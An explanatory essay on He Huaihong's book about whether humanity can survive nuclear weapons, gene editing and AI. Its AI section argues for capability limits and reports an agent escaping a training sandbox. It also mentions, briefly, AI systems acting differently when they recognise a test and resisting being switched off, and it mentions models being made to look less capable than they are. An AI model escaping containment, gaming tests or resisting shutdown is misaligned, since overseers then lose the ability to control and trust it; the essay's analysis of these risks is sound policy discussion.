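# He Huaihong's book Does Humanity Still Have a Future? (人类还有未来吗)

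## The author, the book and its structure

*Does Humanity Still Have a Future?* (人类还有未来吗) is a book by He Huaihong, a Chinese ethicist and professor of philosophy at Peking University. It came out around 2020. In it, He asks whether humanity can survive its own technology, focusing mainly on weapons of mass destruction, gene editing and artificial intelligence. He came to these subjects late, after writing for most of his career about justice, conscience and Chinese history. He brought from that work a theory of minimal duties known as bottom-line ethics (底线伦理).

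### He Huaihong

In the 1980s, He Huaihong worked mainly on Western philosophy and translated ten major works in the field, according to the Berggruen Institute's fellow profile, *Huaihong He*. Among those relevant to this book is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he translated with others. Rawls starts from the fact that free people disagree about what makes a life good, and looks for principles of justice they could all accept anyway. Rawls also distinguishes what people owe one another from acts of heroism or self-sacrifice, which are good but not required.

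The other is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Nozick held that individual rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even when violating them would produce more good overall. Rawls and Nozick disagreed about nearly everything to do with wealth and the state, but both put certain constraints on conduct ahead of any idea of the ideal life or society, as He Huaihong does in his own ethics.

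From the 1990s he wrote more in his own voice. *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论) and *Social Ethics in Transitional China* belong to his work on ethical principles. In *Hereditary Society* (世袭社会) and *Selection Society* (选举社会), he interpreted Chinese social history through traditional ideas of justice. "Selection" refers to the choosing of officials, above all through the imperial examinations. *Morality, God and Man* (道德·上帝与人) reflects his long interest in how religious belief relates to modern society.

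He Huaihong was a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China Center in 2019–2020. The institute lists his interests in those years as ethics in the high-tech era, civilisation and desire, and war and peace. These fit the book fairly well: war and peace relates to its discussion of weapons, and high-tech ethics to its discussion of genes and machines. Desire plausibly explains why people keep developing these technologies.

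### Bottom-line ethics

Bottom-line ethics is a minimal morality of basic duties that binds everyone, whatever their ideals. He Huaihong explained the idea briefly and in unusually concrete terms in a 2008 newspaper article, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题* (roughly, "The moral bottom line, seen through the Fan Meizhong affair").

Fan was a schoolteacher in Sichuan. When the May 2008 earthquake struck, he ran out of his classroom ahead of his pupils without calling out to them. He later published a defence of his actions. Online opinion was almost entirely against him until he debated a critic, Guo Songmin, on Phoenix Television, after which more people sympathised with Fan than with Guo. He Huaihong noticed that each man had accused the other of falling below a moral bottom line, and he set out to explain what such a line is.

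He counts a duty as part of the bottom line if a person who neglects it deserves blame. Other acts earn reverence, but failing to do them is more or less forgivable. His example is giving up one's own life to save someone else's. He thinks a society should encourage that kind of sacrifice but not demand it of everybody.

The core of He Huaihong's bottom line is a few prohibitions that he finds in the moral codes of all civilisations: do not kill, do not rob, do not deceive. He also states them positively, as letting people live, and live with dignity, and letting them speak and be heard as equals. Beyond this core, he includes some duty to help people in danger and the basic requirements of each profession. His minimum is therefore more demanding than Nozick's, which included no enforceable duty to rescue strangers, and closer to that of Rawls, who counted mutual aid among the natural duties.

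Fan's case shows how the test works. He Huaihong writes that if Fan had been an ordinary company clerk, running out first would have drawn no moral censure. But a teacher in a classroom has charge of pupils who are often minors, so he is obliged to do something for them, though not to die for them. Fan did almost nothing, and so failed to meet the minimum his job required.

He Huaihong's second charge against Fan concerns the defence Fan published. By giving a reason and a general rule for what he had done in a moment of fright, Fan went from explaining a past act to announcing how he would act next time, and perhaps to suggesting that others do the same. He Huaihong thinks this is a large part of why people were so angry.

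Guo also failed to meet the minimum moral standard, because he breached the duty to let others speak. He interrupted, shouted abuse, attacked Fan's headmaster and at one point walked out. He Huaihong's broader complaint is that Guo condemned Fan's character instead of judging his act. Acts are easier to judge because the standards are clearer. A verdict on someone's character can wait, if necessary until after his death, because people change.

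The article's obvious weak spot is how to determine the bottom line beyond the few ancient prohibitions. He Huaihong argues that a society should settle the fuller content through discussion that is as wide and equal as possible, so that the method itself respects the bottom line. This is reasonable for a question like what teachers owe their pupils, where there is plenty of shared practice to argue from. It helps less with embryos or intelligent machines, which the old codes don't cover and on which a society may have to decide before it has agreed.

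### From minimal duties to survival

Such a modest morality may seem an odd starting point for a book about the fate of humanity. The 2008 article covers only what happened in one classroom and one television studio, so the connection below is a reconstruction from He's premises.

An existential threat is a danger that could kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to recover or to direct their own future. A high death toll alone does not make a disaster existential. The Sichuan earthquake killed tens of thousands of people, but the survivors could bury the dead and rebuild.

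Extinction by human action would break the first rule of the bottom line, the rule against killing, on the largest possible scale. People can object to it whatever their view of the good life, because the different futures that Confucians, Christians and liberals want all include people. He Huaihong has spent decades asking what people can agree on despite their different ideals, so he has a natural reason to arrive at survival, which is about the most minimal requirement they could share.

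The fit is not perfect, though. The duty not to kill directly covers a war that wipes out humanity. It applies much less clearly to heritable gene editing, meaning changes to the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm that descendants inherit, because such editing might alter the species without killing anyone. The duty also does not obviously apply to people who never come to exist, and their absence is a large part of what makes extinction worse than other mass deaths. Fault is harder to assign as well. Fan was one man responsible for one class, but thousands of researchers, firms and officials may each add a little to a dangerous technology, and perhaps none of them does anything that the rule against killing would forbid. To cover these cases, He needs further premises about what human beings are or about how responsibility works when many people share it.

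The reconstruction also has a timing problem. He Huaihong could be patient in 2008 because the earthquake was over and the question was whom to blame and for what. Assigning blame afterwards is useless against an existential threat, because by then either nobody is left to do it or the harm is permanent.

In *Ethical Motivations and Prevention of Negative Consequences in Genetic Engineering* (2020), He Huaihong argues that emerging technologies develop fast and have consequences that are hard to predict, so modern ethics needs a new quality, 提前性 (roughly, "acting ahead of time"). In practice, ethicists would have to trace the motives behind a technology and forecast its results more seriously than before. This approach is usually called preventive ethics. It sets limits on a technology before the harm occurs, because nobody could undo the harm afterwards.

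This is slightly at odds with the earlier article, in which He warned readers against guessing at motives. The two positions are probably compatible, since his 2008 warning was about blackening one man's character, whereas in 2020 he wants to study the general kinds of motives that lead people to take up a technology. The loss of certainty is harder to reconcile with the earlier article. He had preferred judging acts to judging persons because the standards for acts were clear. Preventive ethics loses much of that clarity because it restricts people based on a forecast that may be wrong.

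The older article contains a hint of the later view. He compares the earthquake with the sinking of the *Titanic*. An earthquake leaves no time to think, while a slowly sinking ship leaves a little, enough for civilised habits to have some effect. Yet he does not accept instinct as an excuse for Fan's behaviour, because what a person does without thinking depends on the views and habits he formed beforehand. His remedy is daily practice in morals and practical emergency skills. He is already arguing for preparation before a disaster, but for individuals. The 2020 article applies similar reasoning to a whole society and adds legal supervision.

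### The book and the writings around it

The positions attributed to He here come from pieces he published separately, not from the book itself. Those pieces do not show how he ordered the chapters, how much space he gave each threat, or whether he wrote the book as one continuous argument or collected earlier essays. The main source for his ethics is the newspaper article on Fan. The source for his view of technology that is closest in date to the book is the article on genetic engineering, published in a Wuhan University journal in September 2020.

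He had also published an essay on artificial intelligence that March, in a Chinese collection from the CITIC Press Group. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a press release for the collection, gives the essay's title as "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". The philosopher Karl Jaspers used the term "Axial Age" for the centuries around 500 BCE, when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers laid down much of the moral thought people still use.

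The collection grew out of dialogues and workshops that the Berggruen Institute began in late 2017, where Chinese AI scientists and philosophers discussed what is essential to human nature, which ethical framework should govern relations between humans and machines, and which human values, if any, machines should learn. Seventeen thinkers contributed, and He Huaihong was not the only one to take up large and gloomy themes. Zhao Tingyang, another philosopher, called his chapter "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble", and Li Chenyang called his "The AI Challenge and the End of Humanity".

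Song Bing, who edited the volume, found that many Chinese philosophers feared people would lose their autonomy and, in the long run, their sense of purpose. Others disliked the eagerness to tinker with the human genome. Confucians seemed to her the most alarmed, because machines that offer affection or care for the elderly threaten the family bonds on which Confucian ethics rests. But Song also described a strand of Chinese thought that does not place human beings at the centre of the world and is fairly relaxed about change and uncertainty. A thinker of that kind might not find the question in He's title especially frightening. The question is fully compelling only to someone who thinks the continuation of humanity matters a great deal, and the duty to let people live only partly supports that view.

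An ethics of prevention has a different task in each of the three cases. Weapons of mass destruction already exist, and governments built them to destroy, so the task is to keep them from being used. Gene editing also exists, but its users mostly want to cure or improve people, so the task is to restrain a dangerous practice whose aims many would share. With artificial intelligence, the gravest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It did not exist when He was writing, so the task is to limit it before anyone builds it.

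The 2020 article suggests that He Huaihong's answer to the title's question is conditional. He asks ethics to act ahead of time, which would make little sense if he thought the outcome was already fixed or expected things to go well on their own. On genetic engineering, he does not think scientists' self-discipline will be enough, and he wants governments to strengthen legal supervision. He also wants ethicists to go beyond rules and properly understand human nature and the place of human beings in the universe.

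## Weapons of mass destruction and gene editing

He Huaihong wrote about nuclear war roughly fifteen years before the book, in *War, Politics and Morality* (战争、政治与道德, 2005), an article on the ethics of international relations. Most of the article is about war in general, but he brings up nuclear weapons at the start, where he asks why the Cold War never became a third world war, and again near the end, where he considers states' obligations to one another.

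### Nuclear weapons

He Huaihong takes his explanation of the long nuclear peace from the French thinker Raymond Aron, who summed up the Cold War as "peace impossible, war improbable". The two blocs were too hostile to make peace, but they avoided war because they feared perishing together. He Huaihong adds that the will to survive and a leap in the technology of killing together held back further killing, in what he sees as an unintended alliance of good and evil.

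He reverses Aron's phrase to describe the years after the Cold War as "war impossible, peace unlikely," where war means world war. In 2005 he saw no sign of one, expected local wars to continue, and thought the world was closer to peace than it had been. But he also asked, without answering, whether the calm was more like that of 1815, after which Europe went almost a century without a general war, or that of 1914. He thought the Taiwan Strait was the most likely place for a direct clash between great powers, and that China's chances of peace might be falling while the world's were rising.

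He Huaihong's account of how wars develop gives a reason to doubt that the restraint will last. He follows Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, in arguing that a side that uses force without limit gains an advantage over a side that holds back, so the second side has to follow. Until one of them wins, each must fear defeat, and neither fully controls what it does. Fighting also creates hatred between peoples who had none before. He Huaihong compares war to a beast that stops obeying its master once loose, and calls a war that has begun nearly irreversible.

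He does not apply this to deterrence, but it weakens Aron's argument. Fear of mutual destruction deters leaders who are calm enough to compare outcomes. That explains fairly well why nobody has started a nuclear war on purpose. It gives less reason to expect restraint once a conventional war has started, over Taiwan for example, and both governments are losing control of events.

He Huaihong thinks political leaders should decide whether to use force. Clausewitz associated passion with the people, will and courage with the army, and reason with the government, and wanted the government in charge. He Huaihong contrasts this with Erich Ludendorff, a German commander in the First World War who wanted politics to serve war and the whole population to take part in it. That idea did great harm to Germany and the world. He Huaihong concludes that political control has to begin in peacetime, because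 public hostility is already a potential war and can grow until even a clear-headed leader cannot manage it.

He Huaihong considers political control insufficient, since a government can pursue its own advantage rationally and be indifferent to everyone else. He therefore adds two moral requirements. Leaders must have regard (顾及) for other countries and for humanity as a whole, and they must accept boundaries on the means they use. A country's own interests normally come first, but they give way when a slight gain at home would do grave damage abroad, especially if it would cost many lives. His example of a boundary is the rule against killing innocent people. A leader may cross such a boundary only when a higher duty overrides it, not to gain an advantage.

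These demands apply bottom-line ethics to states. An individual may sacrifice himself for strangers, but He Huaihong denies that a leader may sacrifice a whole people for them. He therefore does not expect saintly self-sacrifice from states, but he ranks their minimal duties above personal morality because so many lives depend on them.

A nuclear attack on a city would clearly violate the rule against killing the innocent. But deterrence consists of threatening such an attack, and in the 2005 article He Huaihong does not say whether a state may threaten an attack that it may not carry out. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the American political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) calls this difficulty a paradox of usability. A weapon deters only if there is some prospect of its use, but a weapon that is easy to use could produce highly immoral consequences. Nye had published a book on the subject in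 1986, and in 2023 he found the paradox unchanged.

One possible reply is that preventing a world war might fall under He Huaihong's exception for higher duties and so override the boundary. But he rules out exceptions based on a group's calculation of its own interest, and nuclear states usually justify their arsenals by their own security. On his principles, a defence of deterrence would have to show that it protects the people being threatened as well as those threatening them. Aron's argument has this form, because preventing a war protects both sides.

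A more practical objection is that the peace may have depended heavily on luck. *核兵器のない世界のために* (roughly, "For a world without nuclear weapons"; Kawai, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2022 warning that "luck is not a strategy". It also cites a 2018 expert group that accepted that deterrence may promote stability in some circumstances but thought it a dangerous long-term basis for global security.

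*China's Perception of Existential Risk* (Gittings, 2024) points out that a small risk over a limited period becomes a larger one over a longer period. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but decades without a nuclear war are compatible with a rate that would be intolerable over centuries. He Huaihong's question about 1815 and 1914 is partly about what the current rate is.

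In his 2005 article, He Huaihong uses "irreversible" to mean that leaders cannot easily stop a war once it has begun. A nuclear war could also be irreversible in a stronger sense, by making recovery impossible. Countries have recovered from terrible wars, though, and the article gives no estimate of how likely it is that a nuclear war would prevent recovery.

China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first resembles the boundaries He Huaihong describes, since it rules out one use of the weapon in advance. John Gittings, a former East Asia editor at *The Guardian*, reports that Chinese scholars cite this policy and the country's relatively small arsenal as signs of a more moral position. He is not convinced, because the arsenal is growing and in 2018 China joined the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in opposing the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In 2022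 the five declared that a nuclear war could never be won and should never be fought, which Gittings considers at odds with their forces and policies. A no-first-use policy also does not rule out retaliation against cities.

The agreements on these arsenals have weakened since He Huaihong wrote. New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. That August, Jiang Tianjiao (2026) judged in *What is nuclear order?* that the Cold War system of nuclear rules had irreversibly ended and that no new one had taken shape.

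### Biological and chemical weapons

The argument from mutual destruction works best for a few governments that can identify an attacker and have a great deal to lose. It works poorly for biological weapons, because an outbreak may look natural at first and a small group may have no cities to retaliate against. He Huaihong does not discuss biological weapons in the 2005 article.

Biberman and Moreno (2024), in *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, write that states largely abandoned biological weapons for decades. They fear that advances in genetic engineering will end this restraint, and that destruction on a nuclear scale is "fast becoming as accessible as a cyberattack". That is a strong claim, since a group would still have to make a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. But even a much smaller drop in difficulty would matter, because more people would be able to decide on an attack.

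In 2005, He Huaihong considered small armed groups a limited danger. He wrote that terrorism troubled Russia severely because of Chechnya, but that the challengers were quite weak and the conflict was unlikely to become an international one. A group with a contagious pathogen, however, could be weak in every other respect and still threaten people on several continents, and it could not call the pathogen back. His rule against killing the innocent applies to such an attack as plainly as to a nuclear one. But he addresses his restraints to statesmen, who weigh the interests of a country, and some of the people who might use a biological weapon do not answer to any country.

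Chemical weapons are less of a threat to human survival. They can kill thousands of people horribly, but the poison does not reproduce, and an attacker would need enormous quantities to threaten people everywhere. The moral objection to using them is just as strong, but it does not depend on a threat to humanity's survival.

### Treatment, enhancement and inheritance

Two distinctions matter in judging gene editing, and people often confuse them. The first is between treatment, which corrects or prevents a disease, and enhancement, which gives a healthy person some advantage, such as greater height or a better memory. The second is between edits to a patient's body cells, which disappear when the patient dies, and heritable edits, which later generations can inherit.

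The combinations raise different problems. Editing an adult's blood cells to treat an inherited blood disease affects only the patient. Editing an athlete's muscle cells to make him run faster would be an enhancement, but it too would affect only him. Correcting a disease gene in an embryo is a treatment that later generations inherit. Editing an embryo for intelligence would be an inherited enhancement, though no one knows how to do it.

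In *基因编辑带来什么危机?* (roughly, "What crisis does gene editing bring?"), the biologist Rao Yi (2019) argues that the law should allow the editing of body cells under the existing rules for gene therapy, once it is safe and effective, but ban the editing of human reproductive cells, whose effects can be inherited. He argues that heritable editing has little medical necessity, is hard to control and could do great harm to the population, and that most families who carry a disease gene could use screening instead. He also fears that a society that permitted any heritable editing would struggle to limit which genes people edited, how many, and who did the editing.

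Rao's argument about screening is strong for most families but doesn't apply to a few. If both parents carry two copies of a gene that causes a recessive disease, for instance, they have no unaffected embryo to choose. Under a complete ban, those couples would have to give up having a healthy child genetically related to both of them, for the sake of a limit that protects everyone else.

In 2020 He Huaihong called for stronger legal supervision, which could mean a ban on heritable editing or a strict licence for rare cases. His principles give a reason to worry about inheritance. In 2005 he argued that a leader has no right to choose sacrifice on other people's behalf. Parents who consent to a heritable edit accept a risk for their child and that child's descendants, none of whom can refuse it. Parents often make risky decisions for their children, but few of those decisions have effects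 that grandchildren inherit biologically.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, then an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He had tried to disable the embryos' CCR5 gene, which codes for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. He hoped this would make the girls more resistant to infection. On 28 November he defended the experiment at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

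The edit was heritable, and it is hard to classify as treatment or enhancement, since the girls had no disease for it to cure. In *问什么?* (roughly, "What should we ask?", 2018), the bioethicist Derrick Au (區結成) and Xie Dongyu, a philosophy graduate, discussed consent. Au doubted that the parents could have given informed consent, because scientists did not know the long-term risks of removing CCR5. Xie asked whether the experiment would have been acceptable even with consent.

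In January 2019, provincial investigators in Guangdong reported that He Jiankui had pursued personal fame and profit, raised his own funds, deliberately evaded supervision and organised the work privately. At the end of that year, a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Several Chinese bioethicists found this inadequate. In *Chinese Bioethicists*, Lei Ruipeng and Qiu Renzong (2020) objected that the court had published no information or reasoning of its own, and that the wording reported by the Xinhua news agency was ambiguous. It referred to violations of regulations and medical ethics, and to the use of embryo editing before anyone had proved it safe and effective. Lei and Qiu thought the crime went beyond illegal medical practice. The wording does leave a gap, because a court that objected only to unproven safety would have no objection once the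 technique became safe.

In *2020 再看基因編輯嬰兒* (roughly, "The gene-edited babies, seen again in 2020"), Au (2020) asked whether the affair was only the crime story of a mad scientist. He thought that treating it only as violations by individuals and institutions could not solve the ethical problem. China still had to improve its oversight of human experiments, and scientists still had to clarify the limits of genome editing and be more open about their work. The health authorities had published draft rules in February 2019 that classed gene editing as high-risk and required registration for human trials, but Au had seen little sign of progress since.

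The experiment would fail He Huaihong's own tests on fairly ordinary grounds. A researcher who edits an embryo takes on a professional duty to the future child, as a teacher does to a class, and He Jiankui exposed the twins to unknown risks for a modest possible benefit. The case also supports He Huaihong's doubt that scientists' self-discipline is enough. One man with private money made the decision, and the authorities acted after the children had been born, when punishing him could not undo the edit.

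Chinese law has since become stricter. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it an offence in serious cases to implant an edited human embryo. The most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison. State Council regulations on new biomedical techniques apply from May 2026.

### Equality and the species

Equality is one reason He Huaihong's ethics has a bottom line. He wrote in the 2005 article that the morality of an elite could guide everyone else in traditional societies, but that a modern society of equals with different ideals needs basic principles that all can share. Heritable enhancement could damage that equality. The steps that follow are a reconstruction from this premise and from his books on Chinese social history.

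Suppose rich families could buy gene edits that improve their children's health, memory or concentration. The children would do better at school, earn more, and pass on both the money and the edits. After a few generations, class differences would be partly biological. Inherited enhancement would make the hereditary society and the selection society of He Huaihong's two histories harder to tell apart, because a fair examination could still select people whose grandparents had paid for their advantage.

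One could object that inequality is a reason for the state to provide the same edits to everyone rather than ban them. This answers the argument from wealth, but a public enhancement programme would have to choose what sort of person a child should ideally be. People with very different ideals can agree that a fatal childhood disease is bad, but they do not agree on which traits are ideal, and bottom-line ethics exists largely to avoid forcing such a choice on them.

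The effect of gene editing on the species depends on its scale. Suppose a person carries an edit on both copies of a gene, everyone has two children with an unedited partner, and the edit does not affect survival. Both children inherit one copy, as do, on average, two of the four grandchildren and two of the eight great-grandchildren. One experiment therefore has very little effect on humanity as a whole. Changing the species would take many families making similar edits, or an edit that gave its carriers many more descendants. Each family might have a reasonable motive, and the species might change without anyone having decided to change it. Reversal would then be very difficult, because somebody would have to find the carriers and persuade or force them to undo the edit in their own children.

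Han Shuifa, a colleague of He Huaihong's in the Peking University philosophy department, rejects the assumption that such change would be a loss. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (roughly, "Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence", 2019), he argues that technology is already altering human nature and that people must now consciously advance their own evolution. Han thinks this justifies a positive view of the future and finds it inconsistent to deny that human beings must change.

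Han is right that the present human form does not deserve protection merely because it is the present one, and anyone who wants to protect it needs to explain what in it is worth protecting. He Huaihong accepts something like that burden when he asks ethicists to study human nature. But parents, clinics and governments, rather than Han's "people" acting together, will make the decisions for descendants who cannot take part. A society still unsure what it values in human beings has some reason to postpone changes it could not reverse.

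## Artificial intelligence and the case for limiting machine power

Somebody has to launch a warhead or edit an embryo's genes. But an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, might do many things that nobody specifically decided on. This is a difficulty for an ethics of duties, because duties bind people and it is unclear whether they could bind a machine.

He Huaihong's chapter on AI appeared in the Chinese collection of March 2020. The contents list in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* shows that Springer's English edition omits it. The argument below is a reconstruction from his ethics of minimal duties, his 2005 article on war and his 2020 article on genetic engineering. It does not summarize the chapter or the book.

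### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Human beings dominate other species through intelligence, not strength.
2. A machine that surpassed people in intelligence could end that dominance.
3. People cannot know in advance what such a machine would aim at.
4. Where a loss would be permanent, people should set limits before it can happen.

If all four are true, people should restrict what machines are able to do before anyone builds a superintelligence, and should not rely on the values they have tried to teach it. The ability to use violence would be the first thing to restrict.

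The premise about dominance is roughly right, but it leaves out that humans dominate because large groups of them cooperate, make tools and pass on what they learn. A lone person without tools does badly against a tiger. Even if a single very clever machine would not be much of a threat, machines could also have the advantages of a group, because developers can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once and the copies can exchange what they find.

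Whether greater machine intelligence would end human dominance depends on what the machine has access to. A system that can write to strangers, spend money and run programs has many ways to take things from people, even without a body, because it can persuade or pay others to act for it. It would have few if it could only answer mathematical questions on an isolated computer.

People could lose the power to direct their own future without anyone being killed, if they lived comfortably under machines that made all the important decisions. The rule against killing does not cover that outcome. He Huaihong's positive version of the bottom line covers it better, since it requires letting people live with dignity and be heard as equals.

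The claim that people cannot know a machine's aims is too strong, because developers can learn something about them by testing how a system behaves. But a system that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and good behaviour at one level of ability is weak evidence of good behaviour at a much higher level. It is more defensible to claim that people cannot know a machine's aims well enough to risk everything on being right about them.

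A machine might also want nothing in the human sense and still pursue a goal, as a chess program pursues checkmate. It could still be dangerous, because having more resources and not being switched off help with most goals in the wider world. In the survey *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (roughly, "On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022) reports that between 2017 and early 2021 Chinese scholars debated both whether existing AI had agency and what dangers a future AI with agency might bring. The argument here depends only on the question about future AI.

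### Limits before harm

Preventive ethics favors limiting a technology early because a society that waits too long may be unable to undo the harm. If the limit proves premature, the society can lift it later and will have lost only the benefits of the intervening years.

The years lost to delay also matter. Suppose a limit on AI delayed medical advances that would save 100,000 lives a year, and the catastrophe it guarded against would kill all eight billion people alive. Counting only those lives, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80,000.

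This calculation justifies too much, because almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster, and nobody can estimate a chance of 1 in 80,000 with any confidence. Preventive ethics therefore needs a further condition, such as a plausible account of how the harm would occur and why a later limit would fail. Superintelligence meets that condition fairly well, because a system that outwits its supervisors could also resist their attempts to restrict it.

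Preventive ethics also puts the burden of proof on developers. If critics had to show that a system is dangerous before anyone could restrict it, they would usually lose, because the evidence they need is the very harm they want to prevent. The burden is unfair to developers whose systems are safe, but they can at least run tests and publish the results.

### Capability limits and value alignment

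Value alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct agree with what people want or ought to want. A capability limit restricts what the system can do, whatever its aims. For example, alignment would keep a system from opening a laboratory door that it is able to open, while a capability limit would make it unable to open the door.

He Huaihong's general outlook favours limits. In the Fan Meizhong case, he preferred to judge the act and leave judgment of Fan's character for later. Alignment requires judging something like the machine's character, and with a superintelligence that judgment cannot be postponed. Limiting a machine's power also avoids much of the dispute over whose values it should learn, because people with very different ideals can agree that it should not control missiles.

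He Huaihong's view that political leaders should decide on the use of force gives a more specific reason to restrict violence, because a machine that selects and attacks its own targets takes that decision away from anyone who could be held accountable for it. Two automated forces could also escalate a clash before either government understood what was happening, and he thought a war was nearly irreversible once it had begun.

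However, limits on machine power are not enough. "Do not deceive" is part of the core of bottom-line ethics, and restricting weapons or network access will not stop a system from deceiving the people who consult it. A medical system with access only to a screen can still kill patients by giving convincing but bad advice. A sensible version of the proposal would continue work on alignment and use limits to contain the damage when alignment fails.

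Limits can also apply either to a system's own ability or to its access, meaning the tools, networks, money and weapons that people connect to it. Access is much easier to inspect, but restrictions on it work only as well as the barrier that enforces them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The escape suggests that a limit on access becomes less reliable as ability grows, which is a reason to limit ability too, though one escape does not show that barriers are useless.

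### An illustration

The following example does not come from He Huaihong. A hospital might use a system that examines chest scans and sends a written opinion to a doctor. The system can't order treatment, contact other computers or alter its own program. The rule would allow it even if it were far better than any human radiologist, because it is superior at only one task and a person acts on the result.

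Suppose a defence ministry wants a general agent that can plan operations, write and run software, and direct armed drones. The rule would forbid it, even if the developer showed that the agent had refused every unlawful order in testing. Those refusals are evidence about the agent's values, and the rule is meant to avoid depending on such evidence. The ministry could still use software to analyse maps or schedule repairs.

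Most of the difficult cases lie between these two. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is narrow but violent, and it may protect a city. A general agent with an ordinary internet connection has no weapons, but it might break into a hospital's computers or a system that controls weapons. A rule about violence therefore has to specify whether cyberattacks count as violence. They probably should when lives depend on the target, and if so, giving such an agent internet access is itself dangerous.

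The hospital system may also be less narrow than it looks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that AI developers mostly train one system to predict a very large body of data, then use various methods to harness the resulting intelligence, rather than building each ability separately. A diagnostic tool made this way could be built on a general model with many abilities the hospital never asked for. The restriction would then apply only to what the tool can access, and it could do more if somebody connected it to something else.

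### Comparison with weapons and gene editing

AI differs most from the other two technologies in agency. It takes people to launch missiles and edit embryos, so laws and threats aimed at those people can work. A threat of punishment may have no effect on a machine. Deterrence depends on an opponent who fears destruction, and there is no good reason to assume that an AI system does.

Reversibility is more complicated. A nuclear war could do permanent damage within hours, while heritable edits would take generations to spread through the species. AI is at first the easiest of the three to reverse, because a developer that holds every copy of a model can switch it off, but this stops being possible once others have copies. Even without any machine resisting, AI might become similarly hard to reverse if hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on systems too important to turn off.

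Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium. An edited embryo is much harder to detect, since a small clinic can do the work and the child looks like any other. AI falls between the two. The largest training runs need huge data centres, which are difficult to hide, but the finished model is a file that someone can copy. An inspector also cannot tell what a model can do by looking at the building.

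AI is the hardest of the three to restrict because a great many people find it useful every day. Most people get nothing from nuclear weapons except whatever safety deterrence provides, and heritable gene editing would help only a few families. A strict limit on AI would therefore have opponents well beyond the companies that sell it.

On this comparison, nuclear weapons remain the more immediate danger, because governments could destroy much of the world with the weapons they already have. Preventive ethics applies more strongly to AI, because people can still set limits before superintelligence arrives and because the threat could come from something other than a human decision. This ranking comes from the reconstruction, not from He Huaihong.

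### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed its own capability limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, start from human empowerment, which they regard as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They propose that limits on superintelligence relative to people may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before passing a threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for not relying on alignment alone: even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

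This goes further than the argument from unknown aims. Altman and Brockman think there is a case for limits even if developers solve alignment completely. But their proposal is weaker than a preventive rule modelled on bottom-line ethics, because every limit is provisional. It is more like licensing embryo editing than banning it. Provisional limits may be reasonable, since a permanent limit would forgo benefits long after the danger had passed, but a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to declare its safeguards adequate.

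A limit on ability requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

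loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space.

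Pachocki proposed the measure on 22 November and published OpenAI's own results, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was a good candidate for one of several measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing development but preferred it to counting computing power. The commenter thought much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on chips would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect at least some of them.

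Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He particularly wants to avoid AI systems building better AI systems without human oversight, a form of recursive self-improvement. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it easily, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

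Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks. Loss measures the model before that stage, so two models with identical loss could differ greatly in how well they write software or carry out a long plan. A company that had reached the limit could also keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. Loss might not measure the skills that matter most for the defence ministry's agent.

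A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, whereas they normally want high scores. A company could, for instance, train less on the kind of text the test uses. A secret and varied set of texts would help, but someone independent would have to hold it.

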